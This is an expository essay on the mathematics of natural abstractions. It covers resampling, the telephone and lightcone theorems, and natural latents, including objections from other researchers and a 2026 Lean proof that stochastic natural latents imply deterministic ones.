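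Information theorists usually call this synergy and treat it as the opposite of redundancy. One of their methods, partial information decomposition, divides the information two variables give about a third into a redundant part, a synergistic part and a part unique to each variable. They have proved that no measure of redundancy can have all the properties they think it should have. Wentworth told Jenner, Lang and Chan that he didn't find the method useful for his purposes, because it deals with small systems and he expects a well-behaved definition only for very large ones.

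Simple duplication causes another problem. If we flip ten coins and make an accurate record of each, resampling conserves all ten bits. But each bit appears in only two places, so it isn't a widely applicable concept. Jenner, Lang and Chan therefore suggest replacing several variables at a time. If we sometimes replace a coin and its record together, we lose that bit. Replacing two variables at a time also erases the information in the synergistic example. But a bit with three copies still survives replacement in pairs, and nobody has given a principled rule for how many variables to replace at once.

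### Two claims about graphs

The procedure doesn't require a graph, but Wentworth made two claims about the case where there is one. Let F be everything that resampling conserves.

- **Locality:** if each variable depends directly only on its neighbours in the graph, this is still true once F is known.
- **Independence at a distance:** for any infinite sequence of nested blankets B1, B2, B3, … that have no variables in common, I(B1; Bn | F) tends to zero as n grows.

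The second claim would remove the dependence on one chain, because F is the same for every sequence. Suppose each of the two wires is a long row of variables that all hold the same bit. If we discard any one variable, we can restore it from its neighbours. Resampling therefore conserves both bits, and together they are a sufficient summary for observers in the east and in the north.

Wentworth's argument for independence at a distance starts from the shared quantities that carry information in the telephone theorem. Suppose f1(B1) always equals f2(B2). The two layers don't overlap, so resampling a single variable can't change both. If the variable is in B1, f2(B2) stays the same, and the new value has to keep f1(B1) equal to it. The same holds with the layers swapped. Resampling therefore conserves the shared quantity, which must be part of F. Once F is known, no other shared quantity is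 left to carry information over long distances.

To make this precise, Wentworth applied the telephone theorem again, this time to the probabilities given F. The theorem applies only if the blankets are still Markov blankets once F is known, so he needed the locality claim.

In his proof sketch for locality, he considers one further replacement after a very long run. This replacement doesn't change how the variables are related to F. The new value depends only on the variable's neighbours, so once they are known, F gives no further information about it. Each variable is therefore independent of all the others given its neighbours and F. He then uses the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which turns such statements about single variables into a formula for the whole distribution, with one factor for each group of neighbours.

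The usual form of that theorem assumes that every combination of values is possible. But in a finite system, resampling then conserves nothing, so the theorem doesn't cover the cases that matter. Wentworth later told Jenner, Lang and Chan that the theorem's proof was wrong and that the theorem itself might be false.

A ring of ten clocks shows how it can fail. Each clock has one hand, which points to 12, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Neighbouring hands are at most one position apart, and all the arrangements that fit this rule are equally likely. If we walk once around the ring, the direction of the hands makes either no turns overall, one clockwise turn or one anticlockwise turn. Replacing a single hand can't change this number, because the new hand must still be within one position of both its neighbours. Resampling therefore conserves the number of turns, but it doesn't conserve anything else.

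Suppose the first clock points to 12 and the one opposite it points to 6. On each side of the ring, the hands get from 12 to 6 either clockwise or anticlockwise. Given these two clocks, the direction on one side is independent of the direction on the other. But if we also know that the hands make no complete turn around the ring, both sides must go the same way. Learning the conserved quantity makes the two sides dependent, even though we know both clocks that separate them.

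*Natural Abstractions* contains a weaker version of the second claim that doesn't rely on locality: F determines the limiting summary of every sequence of blankets. Jenner, Lang and Chan only sketch a proof and are not certain it can be completed. Even if it can be completed, this version doesn't guarantee independence at a distance, because F may also contain other quantities, and knowing them can create new dependence, as knowing the number of turns did.

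### A rotating gear

Wentworth's main physical example is a gear spinning in a gearbox. The variables are the positions and velocities of the atoms in small patches of metal, and the blankets are nested layers of the gear. All the layers turn together, so information about the rotation speed can travel any distance through the metal. If resampling conserves only the rotation speed, the remaining motion of the atoms in one patch should be independent of the motion in patches far away. We could then describe the gear with one global number and many local details, and study one region's details without tracking those of the rest of the gear.

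He considered patches a few nanometres across, of about a hundred atoms each, and said that any one gives a reasonably precise estimate of the rotation speed. This is too optimistic for a typical gear. At room temperature, the thermal speed of an iron atom in any given direction is about 200 metres per second. Averaging over a hundred atoms reduces the thermal contribution to about 20 metres per second. But the rim of a gear with a radius of 5 cm moves at only about 5 metres per second when it turns 1,000 times a minute. To measure that speed to within 1% from a single snapshot, we would need nearly 20 million atoms, or a cube of iron about 60 nanometres wide.

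Resampling with the smaller patches still preserves the rotation speed. When we discard one patch, we draw its replacement using all the others, and a 100-gram gear has about 10²² patches. After we replace every patch a million times, the average speed at the rim would typically have changed by less than a millionth of a metre per second.

Other quantities may survive too. If we don't know the gear's temperature, each patch gives some evidence about it, because atoms move faster in hot metal. Two distant patches are then dependent even if we know the rotation speed, so F has to include the temperature as well.

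### The missing limit

The claims about graphs concern infinitely large systems, and Wentworth didn't say exactly what resampling such a system means. He wrote that he was ignoring the difficulties with limits and hoped a mathematician would clean them up. About a year later, Jenner, Lang and Chan noted that no mathematician had done so.

If the system is finite and every combination of values is possible, F is empty. If the system is infinite from the start and we resample one variable at a time, we only ever resample finitely many variables. The rest keep their starting values, so resampling conserves almost every detail of the system. As Lang noted, the surviving information will then often be infinite, and there is no reason to expect a small summary.

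A useful definition has to lie between these extremes. For example, the number of variables and the number of rounds of replacement could both grow, with the rounds growing more slowly, as the stick example requires. But no single rate suits every system, because some quantities last for a time proportional to the number of variables and others last exponentially longer.

Jenner, Lang and Chan suggested defining the limit through the probability distribution of X(t) given X(0), if someone can show that this distribution converges. They would then still need to prove that the resulting F doesn't change under resampling and that it contains every other quantity with this property.

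Wentworth agreed in 2023 that finite approximations were the right approach, and said they were harder than he had expected. He kept the resampling procedure but no longer ran it for infinitely many steps. His lightcone theorem covers a fixed number of steps, and *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses the procedure to build summaries of finite systems.

### The choice of variables

Another difficulty is that the result depends on how we divide the system into variables, and a better treatment of limits would not change that. If we treat the coin and its record as a single variable, discarding that variable leaves nothing to restore it from, and the redundant bit disappears.

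Jenner, Lang and Chan give a less artificial example. Two particles lie on a line, and we know that either both are to the right of zero or both are to the left. Suppose they are at 3 and 5. If we discard the 3, we have to replace it with another positive number because the other particle is at 5, so resampling never changes which side the particles are on.

But we can describe the same particles by their centre of mass, which is at 4, and their separation, which is 2. If we discard the centre of mass, we can't infer from the separation which side of zero it was on. The new centre could just as well be −4, which puts the particles at −5 and −3. The redundant information has disappeared, although only the description has changed. Physicists use both descriptions, and the theory doesn't determine which is right.

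Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one way of dividing up the world, because influences travel through space from each place to its neighbours. Variables that mix the states of five patches of space far apart make little sense, and an agent wouldn't normally observe the patches mixed that way. We can still describe each small patch in many ways, but he argued that this freedom doesn't matter as long as we replace small groups of variables together. A physicist who works on dividing quantum wavefunctions into branches commented that the same problem arises there, and that several researchers solve it the same way. They require the division to stay the same when the description of any one region changes, but not when regions are mixed.

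Jenner was not convinced. He thought it was perfectly reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, even though the centre of mass depends on all of them. He also doubted that replacing variables in groups would make every local change of description harmless, especially in a finite system.

His other objection was that many small changes can add up to a large one. For example, suppose we replace the second number in a row with the sum of the first two, then add that result to the third number, the new result to the fourth, and so on. Each step involves only two neighbours, but the last number becomes the sum of all the original numbers. A rule that allows any sequence of local changes of description therefore also allows the global changes that Wentworth wanted to exclude.

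Locality also helps less with pencils than with gears. A patch of metal has a fixed place in the gear, but pencils move, so a fixed region of space may contain a pencil one day and a cup the next. To resample pencils, we first have to choose variables that each describe one pencil. Lang, who credited the thought to Jenner, pointed out that such variables are already high-level objects. We can then use resampling to find out what pencils have in common, but it doesn't explain why we should divide the world into pencils.

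## Finite distances: the lightcone theorem and natural latents

Like the telephone theorem, resampling only describes information that survives at infinite distance. Jenner, Lang and Chan objected that most interesting abstractions belong to finite distances. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone across the room, but noise makes it undetectable from another galaxy, and nothing will preserve it until the heat death of the universe. Taken literally, the limit puts the rotation speed in the same class as the thermal motion of a single atom, since neither survives at infinite distance. Wentworth totally agreed and said finite distances had been a major focus of his for the past couple of months.

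### A slow leak

Suppose each player in a game of telephone flips the bit with probability 0.001. Each step then keeps 99.8% of the advantage over guessing, so the advantage halves about every 346 steps. The 346th player is right 75% of the time and has about 0.19 bits of information about the original. The 1,000th player has about 0.013 bits, and the information approaches zero as the number of players grows.

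Now suppose the first player ignores the message and whispers the result of a coin flip instead. No information about the message remains in the limit here either, so the telephone theorem describes both rows in the same way. But someone 300 players from the source can still learn something about the message in the earlier row, and nothing about it in this one.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who questioned Wentworth at length about his mathematics, complained in 2023 that the telephone theorem has content only in the infinite case, and that this content isn't the limit of anything sensible about finite cases. He wanted to understand concepts like "window", and there are only finitely many windows. He noted that physicists often use equations that work well in finite approximations and ignore the mathematicians who complain about infinity, whereas he thought Wentworth's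 result worked only in the infinite case.

Soares's complaint is slightly too strong. The proof from shrinking losses uses the fact that the information lost between two layers equals the average divergence between their posterior summaries, and this equation holds at every finite distance. But turning it into a theorem about finite distances that identifies abstractions is much harder.

### Counting the lossy steps

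The obvious attempt uses the fact that the losses along a chain add up to at most H(M0). For any positive number e, it follows that

at most H(M0)/e steps can lose e bits or more

If the source has 10 bits of entropy, for example, at most 1,000 steps can lose 0.01 bits or more, however long the chain is. At each of the remaining steps, by Pinsker's inequality, the posterior summaries on the two sides differ by less than 0.06 in total variation on average.

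The slow leak shows how little it guarantees. The first step loses about 0.0114 bits and every later step loses less, so no step counts as lossy if we set e to 0.012. The posteriors on the two sides of any step differ by at most about 0.002 on average, but the row still loses the whole message.

We can do somewhat better by comparing layers at distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The losses between these layers also add up to at most H(M0), so at most H(M0)/e doublings of the distance can lose e bits or more. About 120 doublings separate a nanometre from the width of the observable universe. For a 10-bit source, at most 20 of them can lose half a bit or more, so at least about 100 lose less.

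This helps only when the source has few bits. The microscopic state of a 100-gram gear has more than 10²⁴ bits of entropy, so it could lose billions of bits at every doubling without violating the bound.

### Plateaus

Jenner, Lang and Chan suggested looking for plateaus, ranges of distance over which information about the source hardly falls. In a simple example, the message is two fair bits, and each player flips the first with probability 0.1 and the second with probability one in a million.

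| Steps from the source | Information about the source |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 bits |
| 10 | 1.01 bits |
| 100 | 1.00 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.99 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.92 bits |
| 100,000 | 0.56 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 bits |

The first bit is like the motion of the gear's atoms, and the second is like the gear's rotation speed. Between about 10 and 10,000 steps, an observer can ignore the first bit and rely on the second, although both are lost in the limit.

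When scales are this far apart, an infinite limit can approximate a finite distance well. One of Wentworth's readers compared his limits to those of particle physics, where the standard theory of collisions describes particles that arrive from the infinite past and leave for the infinite future. This works because a collision is so small and brief that a detector in the same room is, in effect, infinitely far away. But the reader added that nobody has managed to set up the same theory for an expanding universe, which has no suitable infinite past and future.

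If the error rates of many bits were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.1 and one in a million, the table would show a steady decline with no plateau. Jenner, Lang and Chan asked whether real systems typically have clearly separate levels of abstraction or a smooth transition from one to the next. The telephone theorem can't settle this, because it concerns only the end of the sequence.

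Wentworth also told them about a version of the theorem that needs no chain, which he hadn't published. It starts with any variables X1, …, Xn and a target variable Y. We remove the variables one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. Removing all n variables loses at most H(Y) in total, so at least one removal loses no more than H(Y)/n. Removing any other variable at that step would have lost no more. The variables present just before that step are therefore nearly redundant about Y, in the sense that the others can almost make up for the loss of any one. Wentworth hypothesized that interesting abstractions occur where the information about Y plateaus like this.

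Suppose Y is a single fair bit and 1,000 people each have a perfect copy. Removing the first 999 copies loses no information about Y, and removing the last loses 1 bit. The hypothesis predicts this, but the slow leak has a counterpart here too. Let Y be a list of 1,000 independent facts, each so predictable that it has only 0.01 bits of entropy, and give each person a record of one fact. Every removal then loses H(Y)/n, which is 0.01 bits. By this standard every record is nearly redundant, although each contains information that is missing from all the others. A convincing plateau has to last for many removals, and the theorem guarantees only one small loss.

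### The lightcone theorem

In May 2023 Wentworth published an exact result about finite distances. It uses the resampling process on a graph in which each variable depends directly only on its neighbours, stopped after a fixed number of steps, T. Each step can resample several variables at once, as long as no two of them are neighbours and we decide in advance which to resample. The final state X(T) then has the same joint distribution as the starting state X(0), so we can treat X(T) as the system we want to understand and X(0) as a description of it.

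By the lightcone theorem, any regions of X(T) at least 2T links apart are independent given X(0). For example, if T is 10, regions 20 links apart are independent given X(0), however strongly they are connected in the original system.

To prove this, we can give each replacement its own random number. The new value depends only on that number and on the neighbours' current values, so the influence of a random number can spread by at most one link per step. A number used at the first step can therefore affect only variables within T − 1 links by the end, and later numbers reach less far. Two variables that are 2T links apart can't both be within T − 1 links of the same place, so no random number can affect both. Given X(0), the random numbers are the only uncertainty left, and distant regions depend on separate sets of them, so the regions are independent. The argument works for any number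 of regions at once.

A reader suggested the core of this proof in a comment. In his own, longer proof, Wentworth imagined freezing all the variables exactly T links from a region. The frozen shell keeps its starting values, so anyone who knows X(0) knows the shell at every step, and the inside and outside evolve independently. The effects of freezing spread only one link per step, so by the end they haven't reached the region or anything at least 2T links away from it. The same independence must therefore hold in the original process. The theorem is named after an event's future light cone in physics, which is the set of events it can influence without exceeding the speed of light.

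Wentworth said that a year earlier he would have expected the result to hold only approximately, for large T. Another reader thought it was obvious, since at that distance nothing except X(0) could have affected both regions. Wentworth agreed that it was pretty obvious in hindsight, but said it had been much less obvious before he knew what to look for.

The same reader worried that X(0) doesn't really generate the system. Suppose two distant variables are always equal because a long line of perfect copies connects them, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Given X(0), resampling can't change either one, so neither is random. Wentworth answered by comparing X(0) to the unknown bias of a die. Learning the bias also changes the distribution of the rolls, and only averaging over all possible biases recovers the original. The bias is useful because the rolls are independent once we know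 it, just as distant regions are independent once we know X(0).

### How much of the starting state to keep

The reader's other objection was that the theorem only allows us to throw away information that could never have mattered. X(0) is as large as the system itself, so it is hardly a summary. Wentworth replied that resampling destroys a great deal of information about X(0) on the way to X(T), and that this is the information he wanted to discard. He therefore replaced X(0) with the function

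Λ: X(0) → P(X(T) | X(0))

which is the smallest summary of the starting state that gives the same predictions about X(T). Distant regions are still independent given Λ.

The choice of T is a compromise. If T is zero, X(0) and X(T) are the same, so the summary keeps everything and all regions are trivially independent. As T increases, the final state carries less information about the start, but independence is guaranteed only between regions that are farther apart. Once T is large enough in a finite system, no regions are far enough apart for the guarantee to apply. T therefore sets a scale, which the telephone theorem doesn't have. Wentworth described Λ as the whole bag of abstractions at a certain scale, which still has to be divided into separate concepts.

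But Λ is often far larger than the useful information in it. As in the single-bit telephone game, an exact summary has to keep every detail that changes the predictions even slightly.

Wentworth listed two open problems: finding good approximate summaries and representing them efficiently. For the first, he tried splitting the resampling step into independent components that decay at different rates and keeping those that decay slowly. This worked well in some ways but badly with measures of information, because logarithms diverge as probabilities approach zero.

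For the second, he borrowed a trick from statistical mechanics. He divided the system into large regions separated by gaps of 2T, so that the regions are exactly independent given Λ. In a three-dimensional grid with T = 10, cubes with sides of 1,000 cells and gaps of 20 contain about 94% of all the cells. Wentworth then hoped to ignore the gaps and treat the regions as the whole system. He called this step extremely sketchy, though he thought it could work for some purposes.

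### Two conditions that tolerate error

The lightcone theorem provides independence, but it doesn't ensure that an observer could find the summary by looking at the system. The work on natural latents adds a second requirement, that an observer could do so. A latent is a variable used in a model to explain observations but not observed directly, such as the bias of a die. According to *Natural Latents*, the new framework handles approximation well, which was a major gap in the earlier work.

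A latent Λ is natural over two observed variables, X1 and X2, if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. The error is I(X1; X2 | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either variable alone is enough to determine Λ. The errors are H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2).

The conditions are exact when all three errors are zero. Otherwise, the errors measure in bits how far Λ is from satisfying them. The conditions don't involve a chain or a limit, and X1 and X2 can be any two parts of a system.

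In the game with two bits from the table above, take X1 to be the original message and X2 to be what a later player hears. Let Λ be the second bit of the original. After one step the mediation error is 0.53 bits, because the first bits of the two messages are still correlated. After 100 steps that error is practically zero, and the later player's uncertainty about Λ is 0.0015 bits. After a million steps that uncertainty is 0.99 bits. The second bit is a good natural latent on the plateau and a bad one before and after it. *Natural Latents* describes the general case, in which part of a chain's state almost certainly stays the same over some number of steps while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed.

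The main theorem in the paper makes Wentworth's earlier correspondence theorem robust to error. Let U be any variable that approximately mediates between X1 and X2, and let V be any variable that we can approximately work out from either of them. Then

H(V | U) ≤ I(X1; X2 | U) + H(V | X1) + H(V | X2)

To see why, start with someone who knows U, and tell her X1. Her remaining uncertainty about V is at most H(V | X1), so

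H(V | U) ≤ I(V; X1 | U) + H(V | X1)

By the chain rule, X1 carries at least as much information about V and X2 together as about V alone:

I(V; X1 | U) ≤ I(X1; X2 | U) + I(V; X1 | U, X2)

The last term can't exceed H(V | X2), the uncertainty about V that remains after learning X2. Combining the two lines gives the result.

The paper's example is a coin whose bias, or chance of heads, is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The coin is flipped in two batches of 1,000. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own majority result exactly, and the second leaves an average of about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that result. By the inequality, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. The paper's version of the inequality counts the larger redundancy error twice, which gives a bound of 0.12 bits.

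If V is a natural latent, every other variable that mediates between X1 and X2 must approximately determine it. Only natural latents have this guarantee. X1 and X2 are always mediators themselves, because neither has any uncertainty left once we know it. A variable that every mediator determines must therefore be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gives approximate uniqueness as a further consequence, meaning that two natural latents over the same variables carry nearly the same information.

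### The return of the deterministic constraint

When the redundancy condition holds exactly, there are functions f1 and f2 such that

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1

This is the same kind of deterministic constraint that carries information without loss in the telephone theorem. Mediation also requires X1 and X2 to be independent given its value. *Natural Latents* concludes that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the variables are independent given the value of some deterministic constraint between them.

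In the rook's table, Λ is the block, and X1 and X2 must be independent within each block. The earlier table with rows a, b and c passes this test, because in each block one of the variables has only one possible value. In that table, Gács and Körner's common information and the mutual information are both 1 bit. An exact natural latent exists precisely when these two measures are equal.

The telephone theorem guarantees less than this. Its posterior summary satisfies mediation, because the source and a distant layer are independent given the summary. It also satisfies redundancy at the distant layer, which determines the summary, but the source doesn't have to determine it. In the random walk on five squares, the end that the counter reaches carries everything a distant observer can know about the start, but knowing the starting square still leaves an average of 0.52 bits of uncertainty about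 which end it will be.

The position after ten steps leaves only about 0.016 bits of uncertainty about which end will be reached. The end reached is therefore a good natural latent between that layer and one much further out. The quantities in the telephone theorem can become natural latents between distant parts of the chain once the noisy early steps are over.

### Latents that contain their own noise

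This strict form of redundancy excludes some reasonable latents. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (Wentworth and Lorell, August 2025) gave the example of a cold room, where the temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Suppose both happen at nearly the same temperatures. Once you've checked either one, the other tells you almost nothing more about the temperature, but you still don't know the exact temperature.

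Wentworth and Lorell call the temperature a stochastic natural latent. X1 and X2 don't have to determine such a latent Λ, but each has to provide nearly all the information about Λ that they provide together. The redundancy errors are then I(Λ; X2 | X1) and I(Λ; X1 | X2). Whether the room is cold enough to fog the mirror is a deterministic natural latent, which meets the original, stricter condition.

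In the exact case, a deterministic natural latent (the block) exists whenever a stochastic one does. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that an approximate stochastic natural latent likewise guarantees an approximate deterministic one, and in April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for a proof. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in the proof that Wentworth and Lorell gave in August, and the flaw was fatal according to a note now accompanying *Natural Latents*. Gillen's numerical searches found no counterexample to the conjecture. Harwood reported partial results in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, including that any function of X1 and X2 has strict redundancy errors of at most H(X2 | X1) and H(X1 | X2).

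Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026 after about a month of working with language models, and published it as *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. The proof is in Lean, so a computer has checked every step. It covers any two variables with finitely many values. If a latent's stochastic errors add up to ε, then some deterministic latent has errors that add up to at most C · ε, where C is the same for all systems. Lorell's proof gave C = 1,771. Other researchers soon lowered C to below 7, also in Lean, and a separate computer proof showed that C must be greater than 2. One of them also extended the theorem to any number of variables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

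The theorem has to add the errors together. For the coin and its record with 10% errors, a stochastic latent that reveals the coin 1% of the time and is otherwise blank has a mediation error of about 0.526 bits and redundancy errors that total about 0.005 bits. A constant latent, which is deterministic, has a slightly larger mediation error of 0.531 bits. The best deterministic latent with a mediation error no larger than 0.526 bits is the coin itself, whose redundancy error is 0.469 bits, a hundred times that of the stochastic latent. We can make this ratio as large as we like by making the stochastic latent blank more often.

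### When natural latents exist

Lorell's theorem turns one kind of natural latent into another, but it doesn't show that a given system has either kind. *Natural Latents* acknowledges that some distributions have none, even approximately. The coin and its record are an example. They share 0.531 bits of information, which is also the total error of a constant latent. The best deterministic latent is only slightly better, with a total error of 0.469 bits. Since C is below 7, every stochastic latent also has a total error of more than 0.067 bits.

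In a standard example, *Natural Latents* suggests dividing 1,000 rolls of a biased die into two halves and treating the bias as a natural latent between them, because both halves should give about the same estimate. For a coin, a second batch of flips as large as the first halves the variance of the estimate, which provides about half a bit of new information about the bias. This half bit is the stochastic error, and it stays about the same whether each batch has a thousand flips or a million. The information the batches share grows from about 3.9 bits with a thousand flips each to about 8.9 bits with a million. The bias is therefore a natural latent only in the sense that the error becomes small compared with the shared information it explains.

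The paper's case for physical systems is also informal. In a gas at equilibrium, any chunk large enough to contain many molecules gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and chaos should make distant chunks nearly independent given the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell say they expect temperature to be an approximate natural latent, but they don't calculate the errors for any gas.

Another open question is whether every system has a largest redundant variable, one that approximately determines everything else we can read off each part. They offered a second bounty for an answer in May 2025. A reader of Lorell's 2026 post asked about progress on such variables, and nobody in the discussion reported any. Lorell still wanted a simpler proof of his theorem, preferably one that shows how to construct the deterministic latent, because the Lean proof was too unwieldy to write out in prose.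 One of the people who extended the result said the problem was a fun challenge but not particularly important to the study of natural abstractions compared with lots of other things.
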